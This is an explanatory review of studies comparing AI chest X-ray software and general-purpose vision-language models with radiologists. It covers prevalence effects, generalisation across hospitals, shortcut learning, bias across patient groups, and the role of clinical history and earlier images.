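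The study compared radiologists who had lateral X-rays, clinical information and earlier images with tools that had only one frontal image. Plesner thinks this difference explains the result. If so, the tools were held back mainly by the missing information rather than by data limits, but the study can't separate the two effects. The reference panel also had the earlier images, which may have made the radiologists' reports more likely to agree with the panel.

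RSNA describes a few of the errors, and they suggest that both causes played a part. All four tools mistook lung scarring in a 71-year-old man for airspace disease, and all four mistook a long-standing rounding of the angle between the ribs and diaphragm for an effusion. An earlier X-ray would probably have shown that these changes were old. But all four also mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax, and a radiologist can recognise a skin fold without knowing the patient's medical history.

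### Newer products

Studies from 2026 find a similar pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, two general radiologists with less than a year's experience had lower sensitivity than the software but higher specificity. The study lists three earlier comparisons with the same result. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared two products with two radiologists on 353 lung nodules and masses in CT scans. The radiologists found 90% to 94% of them, while the software found 80% to 89% and raised more than five false alarms per scan. The software again did worse when there were multiple nodules, while the radiologists had more trouble with faint, hazy ones.

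Products also differ greatly. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of seven products on 5,235 patients referred by their family doctors for a chest X-ray. The X-rays were a consecutive sample from Sheffield (*Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*). Sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Cancer was present in 1.4% of patients, or about 72 people (Applied Radiation Oncology, *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection*, 2026), so the least sensitive product found around 15 cancers and the most sensitive around 56. All seven had the CE mark required for sale in Europe.

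More training data does not necessarily close such gaps. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) tested two products on 1,707 consecutive X-rays from patients in Ankara who also had a CT scan. One product was trained on a little over 300,000 X-rays and the other on about 4 million. The two did not differ significantly on airspace disease. The product with less training data found more fractures, nodules and effusions but also raised more false alarms on them, which may mostly reflect where each company set its threshold. The products differed in other ways too, so the study can't isolate the effect of training data. It also did not test radiologists alongside them.

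Software can look far better than radiologists when judged by sensitivity alone. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a consecutive Danish sample in which a tool flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' reports flagged 72.3%. Its maker designed the tool to clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, which requires a threshold low enough to miss almost no abnormal ones. Sensitivity also doesn't measure how serious the misses are. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reports that in another Danish study, the tool's misses had worse consequences for patients than the radiologists' did.

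### The same model with fewer sick patients

Even at the same sensitivity and specificity, a model's positive predictive value (PPV) drops when fewer patients are ill:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When fewer patients are ill, a smaller share of a model's positive calls are right, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity were tested on 1,000 people, half of them ill, it would correctly flag 450 ill people and wrongly flag 100 healthy ones, so 82% of its positive calls would be right. If only 150 of the 1,000 were ill, it would flag 135 of them and 170 healthy people, and 44% of its positive calls would be right. At 2.2%, the share of patients with a pneumothorax in the study by Basar and colleagues, the figure would be 9%.

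The same calculation explains the low predictive values in Denmark, where about 19% of the patients had airspace disease. At that rate, the highest sensitivity in the table (91%) and the lowest specificity (63%) give a PPV of 37%. This matches the lowest published PPV, so these numbers probably belong to one tool. In a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, 71% of that tool's positive calls would have been correct.

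The share of patients with disease can differ widely between samples, even when researchers don't select patients for their disease. In Damar and Yaman's study of emergency patients, three quarters had at least one of eight target findings, because only patients who needed a CT scan were eligible.

Radiologists' predictive values fall with prevalence too, so the formula doesn't explain why they did better on the same patients. It also can't explain the high sensitivities and specificities in published tests. *Navigating the Spectrum* cites a review of 59 papers on pneumonia models with a pooled sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 94%, and attributes such good results to datasets in which disease is more common than in a clinic. But prevalence by itself leaves both measures unchanged. The cases must also have been easier, with obvious pneumonias and healthy lungs. Specificity can fall far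 when the people without the disease are not healthy, as it did for patients with four or more findings in the Danish study.

### A new hospital

Accuracy itself can drop when a model moves to a hospital that did not supply its training images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained copies of CheXNet on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, and tested them at each site and in Indiana. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

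| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one site did significantly worse at the other. When Zech and colleagues tested the network trained on both sites, its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, much higher than at either site alone.

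A program could score well by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones were. In the pooled images, about 91% of the patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. The program would therefore have a 73% chance of ranking a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it based on hospital alone. In another 25% of such pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and the program has to guess. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86, which is close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

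A network trained to tell which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal letters that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most small regions of an image were enough, probably because scanners and image processing leave traces everywhere. Another network correctly identified whether every bedside X-ray from Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model trained and used at a single hospital could still predict pneumonia partly from where the X-ray was taken.

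To test whether networks exploit these differences, the team assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. This is strong evidence because the researchers set the prevalence at each hospital themselves.

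The size of the ordinary drop between hospitals is less certain. Indiana had 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence intervals there are wide. The labelling software at Mount Sinai also counted pneumonia that the radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility, so the networks were partly learning different definitions. The network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, perhaps because its training data was more varied, but chance could also explain this. No radiologists took part, so the study didn't measure how much their accuracy would fall after the same move.

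Accuracy can also drop over time. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, a network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. Even when the AUC stays high, the threshold may not work well, as happened in the French test of Hwang and colleagues' algorithm.

### Learning the wrong cue

A network trained to reduce its errors will use anything in the image that predicts the label, whether or not it relates to disease. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. In an extreme example from the pandemic, many teams took their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their X-rays without COVID-19 from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

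DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt COVID-19 detection models to find out what they had learned. The positive cases were 408 X-rays, mostly taken from scientific publications, and the negative cases came from ChestX-ray14. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

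The team then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it affects the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. Saliency maps can mislead, so the researchers tested the markers directly by swapping them between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to less than a two-hundredth of their original value for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top edge, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These effects are very large, but they come from single examples.

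Neither simpler networks nor training on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region, improved the results. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network at another hospital can fail to expose some shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 everywhere, sex will help the network predict the disease at each hospital, even if it detects no sign of disease in the lungs.

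These models probably did little harm. DeGrave told the university's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the data made a large difference, while changing the network made little, and the researchers recommend that every hospital in a study supply patients both with and without the disease.

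Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared the two ways of collecting data. One network learned from COVIDx, a public dataset assembled from many sources. The other learned from patients with and without COVID-19 at the same hospitals, those of Henry Ford Health in Michigan, over the same months. Their AUCs were:

| Trained on | New images from the same dataset | Three outside datasets |
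|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

The Michigan network scored far worse in its own test but performed far better everywhere else. The two training sets were similar in size, so how the researchers chose the patients mattered more than the number of images.

Zhang and colleagues also identified two of the shortcuts in COVIDx. They took normal X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the altered images from the rest. Although these networks had learned nothing about COVID-19, they separated the positive from the negative X-rays in COVIDx with AUCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On the three outside datasets, their AUCs were close to 0.5. Careful collection can therefore remove at least these two cues, but it doesn't rule out others that nobody has thought to look for. The results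 also add to the doubts about the Toronto comparison, where every COVID-19 image was newer than all the others.

Still, some models probably pick up real signs that people overlook. In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence*, a network flagged 17 of 38 X-rays that radiologists had called normal, although the patients had tested positive for COVID-19. It is hard to tell from a count of correct answers whether the network relied on the lungs or on some shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues also found a hint that models use real signs. When they trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive, it whitened the lungs as well as changing the markers.

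### Patients hidden in the average

A single label such as "pneumothorax" covers patients whose X-rays look quite different, and a model can do well on average but poorly on one group of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports such a group in the ChestX-ray14 dataset. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a reproduction of CheXNet and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain.

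A chest drain is a tube that lets the trapped air out, so a patient who has one is already being treated. In the test images, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for them and 0.77 for the patients without one, compared with 0.87 overall. The tube is much easier to see than the thin edge of a collapsed lung, and in the training images its presence was almost enough to predict the label. The network therefore does worst on the patients who need it most, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The earlier ties between models and radiologists on pneumothorax images from this collection may also be weak evidence about untreated patients.

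*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also reports that models performed worse on both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert when the researchers left out X-rays with drains.

A subgroup can also be hard because it is rare or its signs are faint. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13% of the total. They argue that radiologists put particular effort into learning rare, dangerous and subtle forms of disease. That is plausible, but they did not test radiologists on the same subgroups. Radiologists also miss faint disease, such as the pneumonia that only the algorithm of Hwang and colleagues detected.

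Newer software may have overcome the problem with drains. The product that Damar and Yaman tested found about nine in ten pneumothoraces in emergency patients, few of whom presumably had a drain when they arrived. But most of the patients in that study needed urgent care, and small pneumothoraces remained difficult for some of the Danish tools.

Models continue to do worse on some groups of patients because a group is easy to check only if someone has recorded who belongs to it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that hospital records omit many image properties that can lower performance, such as small variations in how the machine acquired the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that answer in text can even fail on an entire diagnosis.

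### Missed disease in under-served groups

Hospitals usually record age and sex, and some also record race and insurance. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses these records to examine networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a pool of all three with 707,626 images. It measures underdiagnosis, defined as how often a network outputs "no finding" for patients whose labels list a disease.

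In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection that records sex, age, race or ethnicity, and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often more common still in patients who belonged to two of these groups. Women and young patients also had the most underdiagnosis in CheXpert and in the pooled data, so combining three large collections did not remove the gap. In ChestX-ray14, however, underdiagnosis was more common in men and in patients over 80, though very few patients were that old.

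The models generally raised fewer false alarms in the groups where they missed more disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because images that were just harder to read would have produced more errors of both kinds.

At least part of the pattern may have a less troubling explanation. If young patients are less often ill and a network's probabilities are accurate, their scores will be lower on average. A single threshold for everyone will then miss a larger share of ill young patients and wrongly flag a smaller share of healthy ones, which is what the researchers saw. This explanation also fits their finding that the network's "no finding" result was more often right for the young than for the old, and for women than for men. Ill young patients are still more likely to be missed, but the remedy might be a different threshold rather than a different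 network. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that separate thresholds would work well, because some groups are too small to set one reliably and the number of combinations grows quickly.

Differences in disease and treatment between groups can also make a model look unfair. To guard against this, the study of diagnosis-specific failure gives every group the same mix of findings before comparing them. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) did something similar for pneumothorax. It found that men and women differed in how often they had a chest drain, and that the performance gap between the sexes was no longer significant once both groups had the same share of patients with drains. Much of the gap had come from models using the drain as a cue for pneumothorax.

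Newer and larger models have not eliminated the differences. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a model trained on images and text had underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR that differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

These findings don't show that radiologists treat the groups more equally. The labels come from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors, too, underdiagnose some diseases in women and Black patients. A model trained and tested on such labels can learn this bias without lowering its test score.

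### Rare findings and children

Hernia, on which radiologists clearly beat CheXNeXt, appears in only 227 of the X-rays in ChestX-ray14, by Zech and colleagues' count. A medical student can learn to recognise a hernia from a textbook and a few examples, but a network like CheXNeXt needs many labelled images. Rarity doesn't explain every loss to radiologists, though. The model also did worse than them on emphysema, which has 2,516 positive images, yet matched them on pneumonia, which has 1,353. How a disease looks on an X-ray and how well its images are labelled also matter.

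Children are rare in the large chest X-ray collections. Patients aged 20 or under account for 2.4% of the pooled images that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used, and for 0.9% of CheXpert. Children also have different diseases from adults, and Matsuo and colleagues write that models trained only on adults do poorly on children. The datasets made for children are small. One from Guangzhou has 5,863 X-rays labeled as pneumonia or normal. PediCXR, from Vietnam, has 9,125 X-rays on which experienced radiologists marked 36 kinds of finding.

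Networks trained on children's X-rays can still perform worse at another hospital. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* tested four kinds of network on the Guangzhou images and on images from a children's hospital in Hainan. The average F1 was up to 0.19 lower in Hainan, and the F1 for viral pneumonia was up to 0.32 lower. An X-ray is a poor guide to whether a virus or a bacterium caused a pneumonia, and the Hainan doctors had also used clinical findings and tests for microbes to make the diagnosis. Some of the drop therefore probably reflects a stricter reference standard.

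Suitable training data seems to be enough for a model to match human readers when the X-ray contains the information needed to answer the question. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a network trained on children's X-rays to sort them into the World Health Organization's three categories of pneumonia. It performed about as well as human readers on all three. It did better on an outside set of images than on images from its own dataset, because the outside set contained more X-rays on which human readers had agreed. The network did worse on X-rays that the readers had disagreed about.

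## What do radiologists know that is not in the image?

In a hospital, a chest X-ray comes with a request form and usually a patient record. Radiologists can draw on several kinds of side information:

- the referring doctor's question, such as whether the patient has pneumonia or whether a feeding tube is in the right place
- symptoms, how long they have lasted, and past illnesses
- vital signs, such as temperature and blood oxygen
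- laboratory results, such as the white blood cell count, which often rises in bacterial infections
- earlier X-rays and scans, with their reports
- a lateral view, which shows lung that the heart hides on the frontal image
- a telephone call to the ward, or a word with the technologist who took the X-ray

Radiologists do not always get all of this information. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, from South Africa, 95.8% of radiologists said they compared new images with any earlier ones, but 72% were dissatisfied with the histories on request forms. The radiologists were evenly split on whether they could write a good report without a history.

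The referring doctor's question also affects what goes into the report. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study of X-rays of children with feeding tubes. The position of the tube's tip was given in 134 of 141 reports when the request asked for it, compared with 4 of 13 when the request did not.

### One patch, two histories

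Suppose a man comes to an emergency department and his X-ray shows a white patch low in the right lung. How likely pneumonia is depends on the patch and on everything else the radiologist knows about him. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after = odds before × LR(history) × LR(image)

The odds are the probability of pneumonia divided by the probability of no pneumonia. The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more common a piece of evidence is in people with pneumonia than in people without it.

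The radiologist who read the Paris X-rays for Hofmeister and colleagues called 67.9% of the patients with pneumonia positive, and 24.4% of those without it. A positive reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 67.9/24.4, or about 2.8, and a negative reading has a ratio of 32.1/75.6, or about 0.42. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20% of the department's X-ray patients have pneumonia, so the starting odds are 0.25. Suppose also that fever with a cough is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others, and that swollen ankles without fever are a quarter as common.

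| What the radiologist knows | Calculation | Odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, no history | 0.25 × 2.8 | 0.70 | 41% |
| Patch, fever and cough | 0.25 × 4 × 2.8 | 2.8 | 74% |
| Patch, swollen ankles, no fever | 0.25 × 0.25 × 2.8 | 0.175 | 15% |
| No patch, fever and cough | 0.25 × 4 × 0.42 | 0.42 | 30% |

Two men with the same patch on their X-rays can have very different probabilities of pneumonia, 74% in one and 15% in the other. A man with fever, a cough and a clear X-ray is twice as likely to have pneumonia as a man with swollen ankles and a patch.

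Multiplying the ratios assumes that history and image are independent both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. This is only roughly true, since sicker patients probably have both more fever and larger patches. If a model gives the first man a 41% chance of pneumonia from the image alone, and its probabilities are accurate, someone who isn't a radiologist can convert that to odds and multiply by four.

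### Does a history make radiologists more accurate?

Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in the CheXNet paper that radiologists do worse on chest X-rays without the patient's history, and cited two early studies. Potchen and colleagues asked in the title of the first, from 1979, whether history gives "direction or distraction". The second, by Berbaum and colleagues in 1985, is about comparison films, which are other X-rays that a radiologist can set beside the new one, so it is more relevant to earlier images than to history.

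Later reviews mostly agree that clinical history helps. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) found 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests with and without clinical information. The information improved accuracy overall and never significantly reduced it. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* reports on a more recent review of 22 studies. Fifteen found an improvement, six found no significant change and one found a decline.

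The size of the benefit is less clear. Loy and Irwig found a smaller effect in studies that used patients' actual histories than in studies where the researchers made up plausible ones. The experiments below all used X-rays. Tudor's comes from *Radiology reporting*, and the rest from the review by Castillo and colleagues.

| Experiment | Images | Readers | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
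| Schreiber, 1963 | 100 chest X-rays | 11 | Significantly more correct readings |
| Doubilet and Herman, 1981 | 7 chest X-rays with 8 abnormalities | Several | Sensitivity rose from 38% to 84% |
| Berbaum and colleagues, 1988 | 44 chest X-rays | 6 | Better detection of complex lesions, but not of simple nodules |
| Cooperstein and colleagues, 1990 | 247 chest X-rays | 5 | No significant change |
| Song and colleagues, 1992 | 109 X-rays of various kinds | 8 | AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.84 |
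| Tudor, 1997 | Normal and abnormal X-rays | 5 | Accuracy rose from 77% to 80% |

Doubilet and Herman found by far the largest effect, but they used only seven X-rays and compared a history that pointed to the abnormality with one unrelated to it. The history on a real request form usually falls somewhere in between. Cooperstein and colleagues studied interstitial disease (which affects the tissue around the air sacs), nodules and pneumothorax, and a general history may not help much in finding a nodule. Tudor's effect of three percentage points is probably closer to what happens in practice. In a much larger experiment with 227 radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history reduced error by 4%.

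These are averages. A history matters most when the image is ambiguous, as in the example of the two men, and it may matter more to beginners. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, which used CT scans of cancer patients, clinical information raised accuracy in detecting the original tumour from 70% to 86% for a radiologist with one year's experience. For a radiologist with 15 years' experience, accuracy rose from 85% to 92%, a change that could be due to chance.

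### How a history changes what radiologists see

A patient's history helps radiologists more when they learn it before looking at the image, as Berbaum and colleagues found in 1994. Nine readers interpreted 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children. Their AUC was 0.745 when they read the history first, 0.693 when they read it only after looking, and 0.675 when they had no history. Reading it afterward was not significantly better than having none. If the history only changed the odds of disease, the order would not matter, so knowing it first probably also helps readers decide where to look and what to look for.

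A patient's clinical history can also make radiologists see signs of disease that are not there. In *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) studied bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways in young children. Some of their X-rays were hard to interpret, and they gave half of these a false history. When a normal X-ray came with a history of bronchiolitis, radiologists reported more signs of the disease, and were more confident, than when the history described a well child. But Castillo and colleagues note that on X-rays with uncertain signs of bronchiolitis, describing the child as well did not significantly reduce the number of signs that radiologists reported.

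Doubilet and Herman's readers made nine false-positive diagnoses, and in every case the history had suggested the disease. In a 2000 study of CT scans, five request forms contained wrong information, and three of the five reports became less accurate after the radiologists read the form. But in *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986), plausible but wrong suggestions led to very few false positives. Castillo and colleagues excluded this experiment from their synthesis because of its weak design.

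Radiologists also respond to the same history in different ways. In *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* (2013), six radiologists read X-rays of 100 children with suspected pneumonia, then read them again six months later with the history. On average, each radiologist changed their answer for 10 of the children on whether the X-ray showed an alveolar infiltrate, the kind of opacity most suggestive of bacterial pneumonia. With the history, three radiologists tended to report infiltrates more often and two less often. After reading that one three-year-old boy had a cough, trouble breathing and crackling sounds at the base of his left lung, four radiologists changed their answer from no infiltrate to infiltrate, and one changed it the other way. The study had no independent diagnosis, so nobody knows which radiologists were right.

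*The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs* (Small, 2021) concludes that the evidence conflicts on how a patient's history affects the reading of chest X-rays, and that a history can narrow the search so much that the radiologist misses something elsewhere in the image. Some radiologists therefore prefer to look at the image before reading the history.

A history that makes the report more accurate may not make the final diagnosis more accurate. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* points out that simple comparisons can show a benefit where there is none, and proposes measuring the combined accuracy of the history and the reading. For example, the radiologist may already have used the fever to arrive at the correct odds of 2.8, a probability of 74%. If the treating doctor, who also knows about the fever, takes the report as evidence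 from the image alone and multiplies the odds by four again, the doctor counts the fever twice. The odds then become 11.2 and the probability 92%.

### Earlier images

An earlier X-ray can show that a shadow has been there for years, so it should mainly prevent false alarms. Studies of mammograms (breast X-rays) fit this. *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?* reviews an experiment in which three radiologists read 116 cases, 24 of them cancers. With earlier mammograms, specificity rose from 85.9% to 93.8% and sensitivity stayed at 69.4%. In another experiment, eight radiologists would have called back 64% of the women for more tests without the earlier images and 27% with them.

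Having earlier images may make radiologists more likely to miss disease. *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* analysed the readings of 612 radiologists and found that they recognised normal cases better when earlier mammograms were available, but detected cancer better without them. The two sets of cases came from different women, though, so some cancers in the set with earlier mammograms may just have been harder to see.

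Access to earlier images may also partly explain why radiologists raised fewer false alarms than the four commercial tools on the Danish chest X-rays.

### When models get the same information

According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI*, Plesner and colleagues suspected in 2023 that AI tools that combine the image with the patient's history and earlier images could become much more powerful, but they knew of none that did so.

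Networks can learn to use a patient's earlier X-ray. *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection* (2026) compared a network given two X-rays of the same patient with one given only the later X-ray. One task was to distinguish patients whose finding had cleared up from patients who had never had it, and another was to distinguish new findings from persistent ones. The single-image network was near chance, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.60. Adding the earlier image raised the AUC by 0.18 to 0.37 on the first task and by 0.12 to 0.34 on the second.

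These gains are large partly because the tasks were about change, which is hardly visible in a single image. We can't infer from them how much better the network would become at diagnosing pneumonia, or whether it would have avoided the Danish false alarms.

Text is easier to supply, since vision-language models accept images and text together and answer in text. But Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found that such models can rely on the text so heavily that the X-ray hardly matters. They gave eight models 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR and asked whether each X-ray was abnormal. Half the X-rays had exactly one of five findings, such as an effusion or an enlarged heart, and half had none. The researchers then removed the image or the text, or replaced one of them with that of a patient who had the opposite label.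 Four of the models had these accuracies:

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 83% | 83% | 81% | 78% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| Image only | 67% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Original image, opposite text | 18% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| Original text, opposite image | 82% | 82% | 80% | 78% |

In the last two rows, the correct answer is the one that fits the original item, so a high score in the last row means the model ignored the new image. Adding the X-ray to the text improved accuracy by at most one percentage point. When the text was wrong, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro must have changed nearly four in five of the answers they had got right. The two models trained specifically on medical data, MedGemma and MedGemma 1.5, also scored only 28% and 26% when the text was wrong.

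Relying on the text can be reasonable, because GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the image. If errors are equally common in both directions, the text has a likelihood ratio of 83/17, or 4.9, and the image has one of 67/33, or 2.0. The text is therefore usually the better guide when the two conflict. But some X-rays are much clearer than others, and a good reader would trust a clear image over a doubtful text. A model that ignored the image would score about 17% in the conflict test, which is almost exactly what GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored. Telling the models to give priority to the image made no meaningful difference.

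Restrepo and colleagues describe the text in some places as the patient's clinical history and in others as the radiologist's report. A list of symptoms probably would not separate normal from abnormal X-rays 83% of the time, so the text may have included the radiologist's findings. The labels also came from the reports, so text with those findings would reveal much of the answer. In that case, the experiment shows that models rely more on a written report than on the image, and it is weaker evidence of how they would use a history of fever and cough.

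The second experiment was closer to the problem of a cluttered patient record. Restrepo and colleagues had GPT-5 write up to five older reports for each patient, on the brain, abdomen, wrist, knee and chest. If the current X-ray was abnormal, all the old reports were normal, and the other way round. With all five reports added, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | No old reports | Five old reports |
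|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% |
| MedGemma | 84% | 80% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 85% | 71% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% |

The stronger models were barely affected, even though a contradictory chest report has some relevance. They also gave much the same answers when the researchers reworded the question, while some weaker models often changed theirs. The ability to ignore unrelated text therefore depends largely on how capable the model is, but even the strongest models in the study failed when the text about the current X-ray was wrong. No radiologists took part, so the results can't be compared directly with Babcook and colleagues' finding that a false history misleads people too.

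### Information that is hard to record

Much of the information that models lack is already in a hospital's computers. A 2018 study cited in Castillo and colleagues' review compared 315 requests for CT and MRI scans with the treating doctors' notes. It found that 43% of the requests were incomplete or inaccurate in a way that could have affected the interpretation. Software could retrieve the notes for a radiologist or a model.

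Other facts get into the record only if someone asks the patient. When technologists recorded patients' symptoms and when the symptoms began, radiologists considered the notes important in 173 of 250 examinations. In another study, 100 patients with abdominal pain filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and past operations. With the answers, one radiologist identified the cause of the pain on CT in seven more patients, and another in four more. A model could also use such answers once they are in the record.

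Even when radiologists consult written information, their reports rarely mention it. In *Consultation and citation rates for prior imaging studies and documents in radiology*, an observer watched radiologists' screens and recorded what they opened. The radiologists cited 116 of the 198 earlier imaging studies they consulted, but only three of the 285 documents. A model trained on images and reports would learn very little about which documents had influenced the radiologist.

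Some of what radiologists know may never be recorded. The treating doctor might say by phone that a patient looks much worse than yesterday, or the radiologist might know that a particular colleague orders an X-ray at night only when seriously worried. A statistical test can show that doctors are using information the model lacks, even if nobody knows what that information is. But someone would have to write it down before the model could use it, and most radiologists in the South African survey were already unhappy with how much their colleagues wrote on the request form.

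## How do general-purpose AI models compare with radiologists on chest X-rays?

The general-purpose AI models behind popular chatbots can also read medical images. In 2026, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 radiology cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

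The test, called RadLE 2.0, penalises confident mistakes. Readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know" for zero points. A correct answer earns more if the reader was more confident, and a wrong answer loses just as much. A reader who stakes *c* points and has a probability *p* of being right can expect to gain

*c* · *p* − *c* · (1 − *p*) = *c* · (2*p* − 1)

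so answering pays only when *p* is above 50%. With full confidence on all 200 cases, a reader would have to be right on 75% of them to match the radiologists' score and on 69% to match Claude Fable 5's.

The gap between models and radiologists is smaller on accuracy alone, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model and came close to the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best model at recognising which cases to leave to a human. Models trained for medicine and open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The Decoder doesn't give separate scores for chest X-rays, and the ranking could be different for them.

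*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 difficult cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Only seven involved the heart or lungs. Scores on this first version of the test are already out of date.

| Reader | All 50 cases | The 13 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Four qualified radiologists | 83% | 89% |
| Four trainees | 45% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 31% |
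| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 3% |

Datta and colleagues chose only cases in which the image was enough to establish a single diagnosis, so the radiologists' lead did not come from information outside the image. They also wanted cases that separate experts from novices.

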